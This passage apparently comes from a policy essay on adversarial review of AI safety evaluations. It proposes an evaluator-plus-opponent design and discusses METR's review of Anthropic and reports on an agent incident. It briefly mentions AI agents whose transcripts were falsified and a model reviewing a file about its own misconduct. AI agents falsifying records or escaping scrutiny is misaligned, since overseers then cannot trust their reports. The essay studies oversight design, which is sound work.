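In the remaining design, a neutral evaluator with full access searches and compiles a file. The developer and a funded opponent then read it, challenge it and ask for further searches before an outside decision maker rules. This combines the evaluator's access with the opponent's motive to look again. Judge Pointer's panel on breast implants worked similarly.

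Suppose the evaluator catches 60 percent of the false passes, which is too few to justify release. If the opponent then catches half of those the evaluator missed, together they catch 80 percent, which is enough. The opponent does not have to be very good on his own, because he starts from the evaluator's file. But if he misses the same false passes as the evaluator, the rate stays at 60 percent and the system should not be released.

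In the Hugging Face reports, only one side could contest the other's work. Wijk and colleagues corrected and edited their draft in response to OpenAI's comments, but had no chance to comment on OpenAI's draft. As a result, the disagreement about the agents' motive was still unresolved when the reports were published. If each side had answered the other, readers might have learned whether OpenAI had evidence against the team's explanation or had not considered it. An opponent could also have asked for the records from May and June, or asked whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. That question was outside the team's remit and is now central to California's lawsuit.

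METR and Anthropic have tried a modest version of such an exchange. In May 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to revise one of its risk reports, METR published its original review of the report and an updated one, and explained how they differed (METR 2026). Readers could see what had changed, but nobody in the exchange was arguing for refusal.

This design needs more qualified people than the others, and there are few of them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. Adding an opponent requires more such people, who may come from the same small circle and share its assumptions.

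AI systems can take over some of the reading. Wijk and colleagues say their investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without AI help. But a model should not be the only reader of a file about its own misconduct, and research on AI judges suggests that a model from another developer may still make similar mistakes. Khan and colleagues' experiments suggest that it would be a partial safeguard to make each side support its claims with exact quotations that a person can check against the original records. When transcripts have been falsified, even an accurate quotation may be untrue, so somebody also has to compare the transcripts with records that the agents could not access.

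The shortage of reviewers would also be less severe if regulators used the full procedure only where it could change the outcome. In the illustration, 65 percent of systems fail the developer's own tests and need no further review. For those that pass, an opponent can concentrate on the few claims essential to the safety case. If there are still too few people to review a system properly, its release is delayed, because the burden of proof is on the developer. The developer bears that burden because it knows most about the system and because a wrong release does ten times as much harm as a wrong refusal. The delay gives developers a reason to help pay for training more reviewers.
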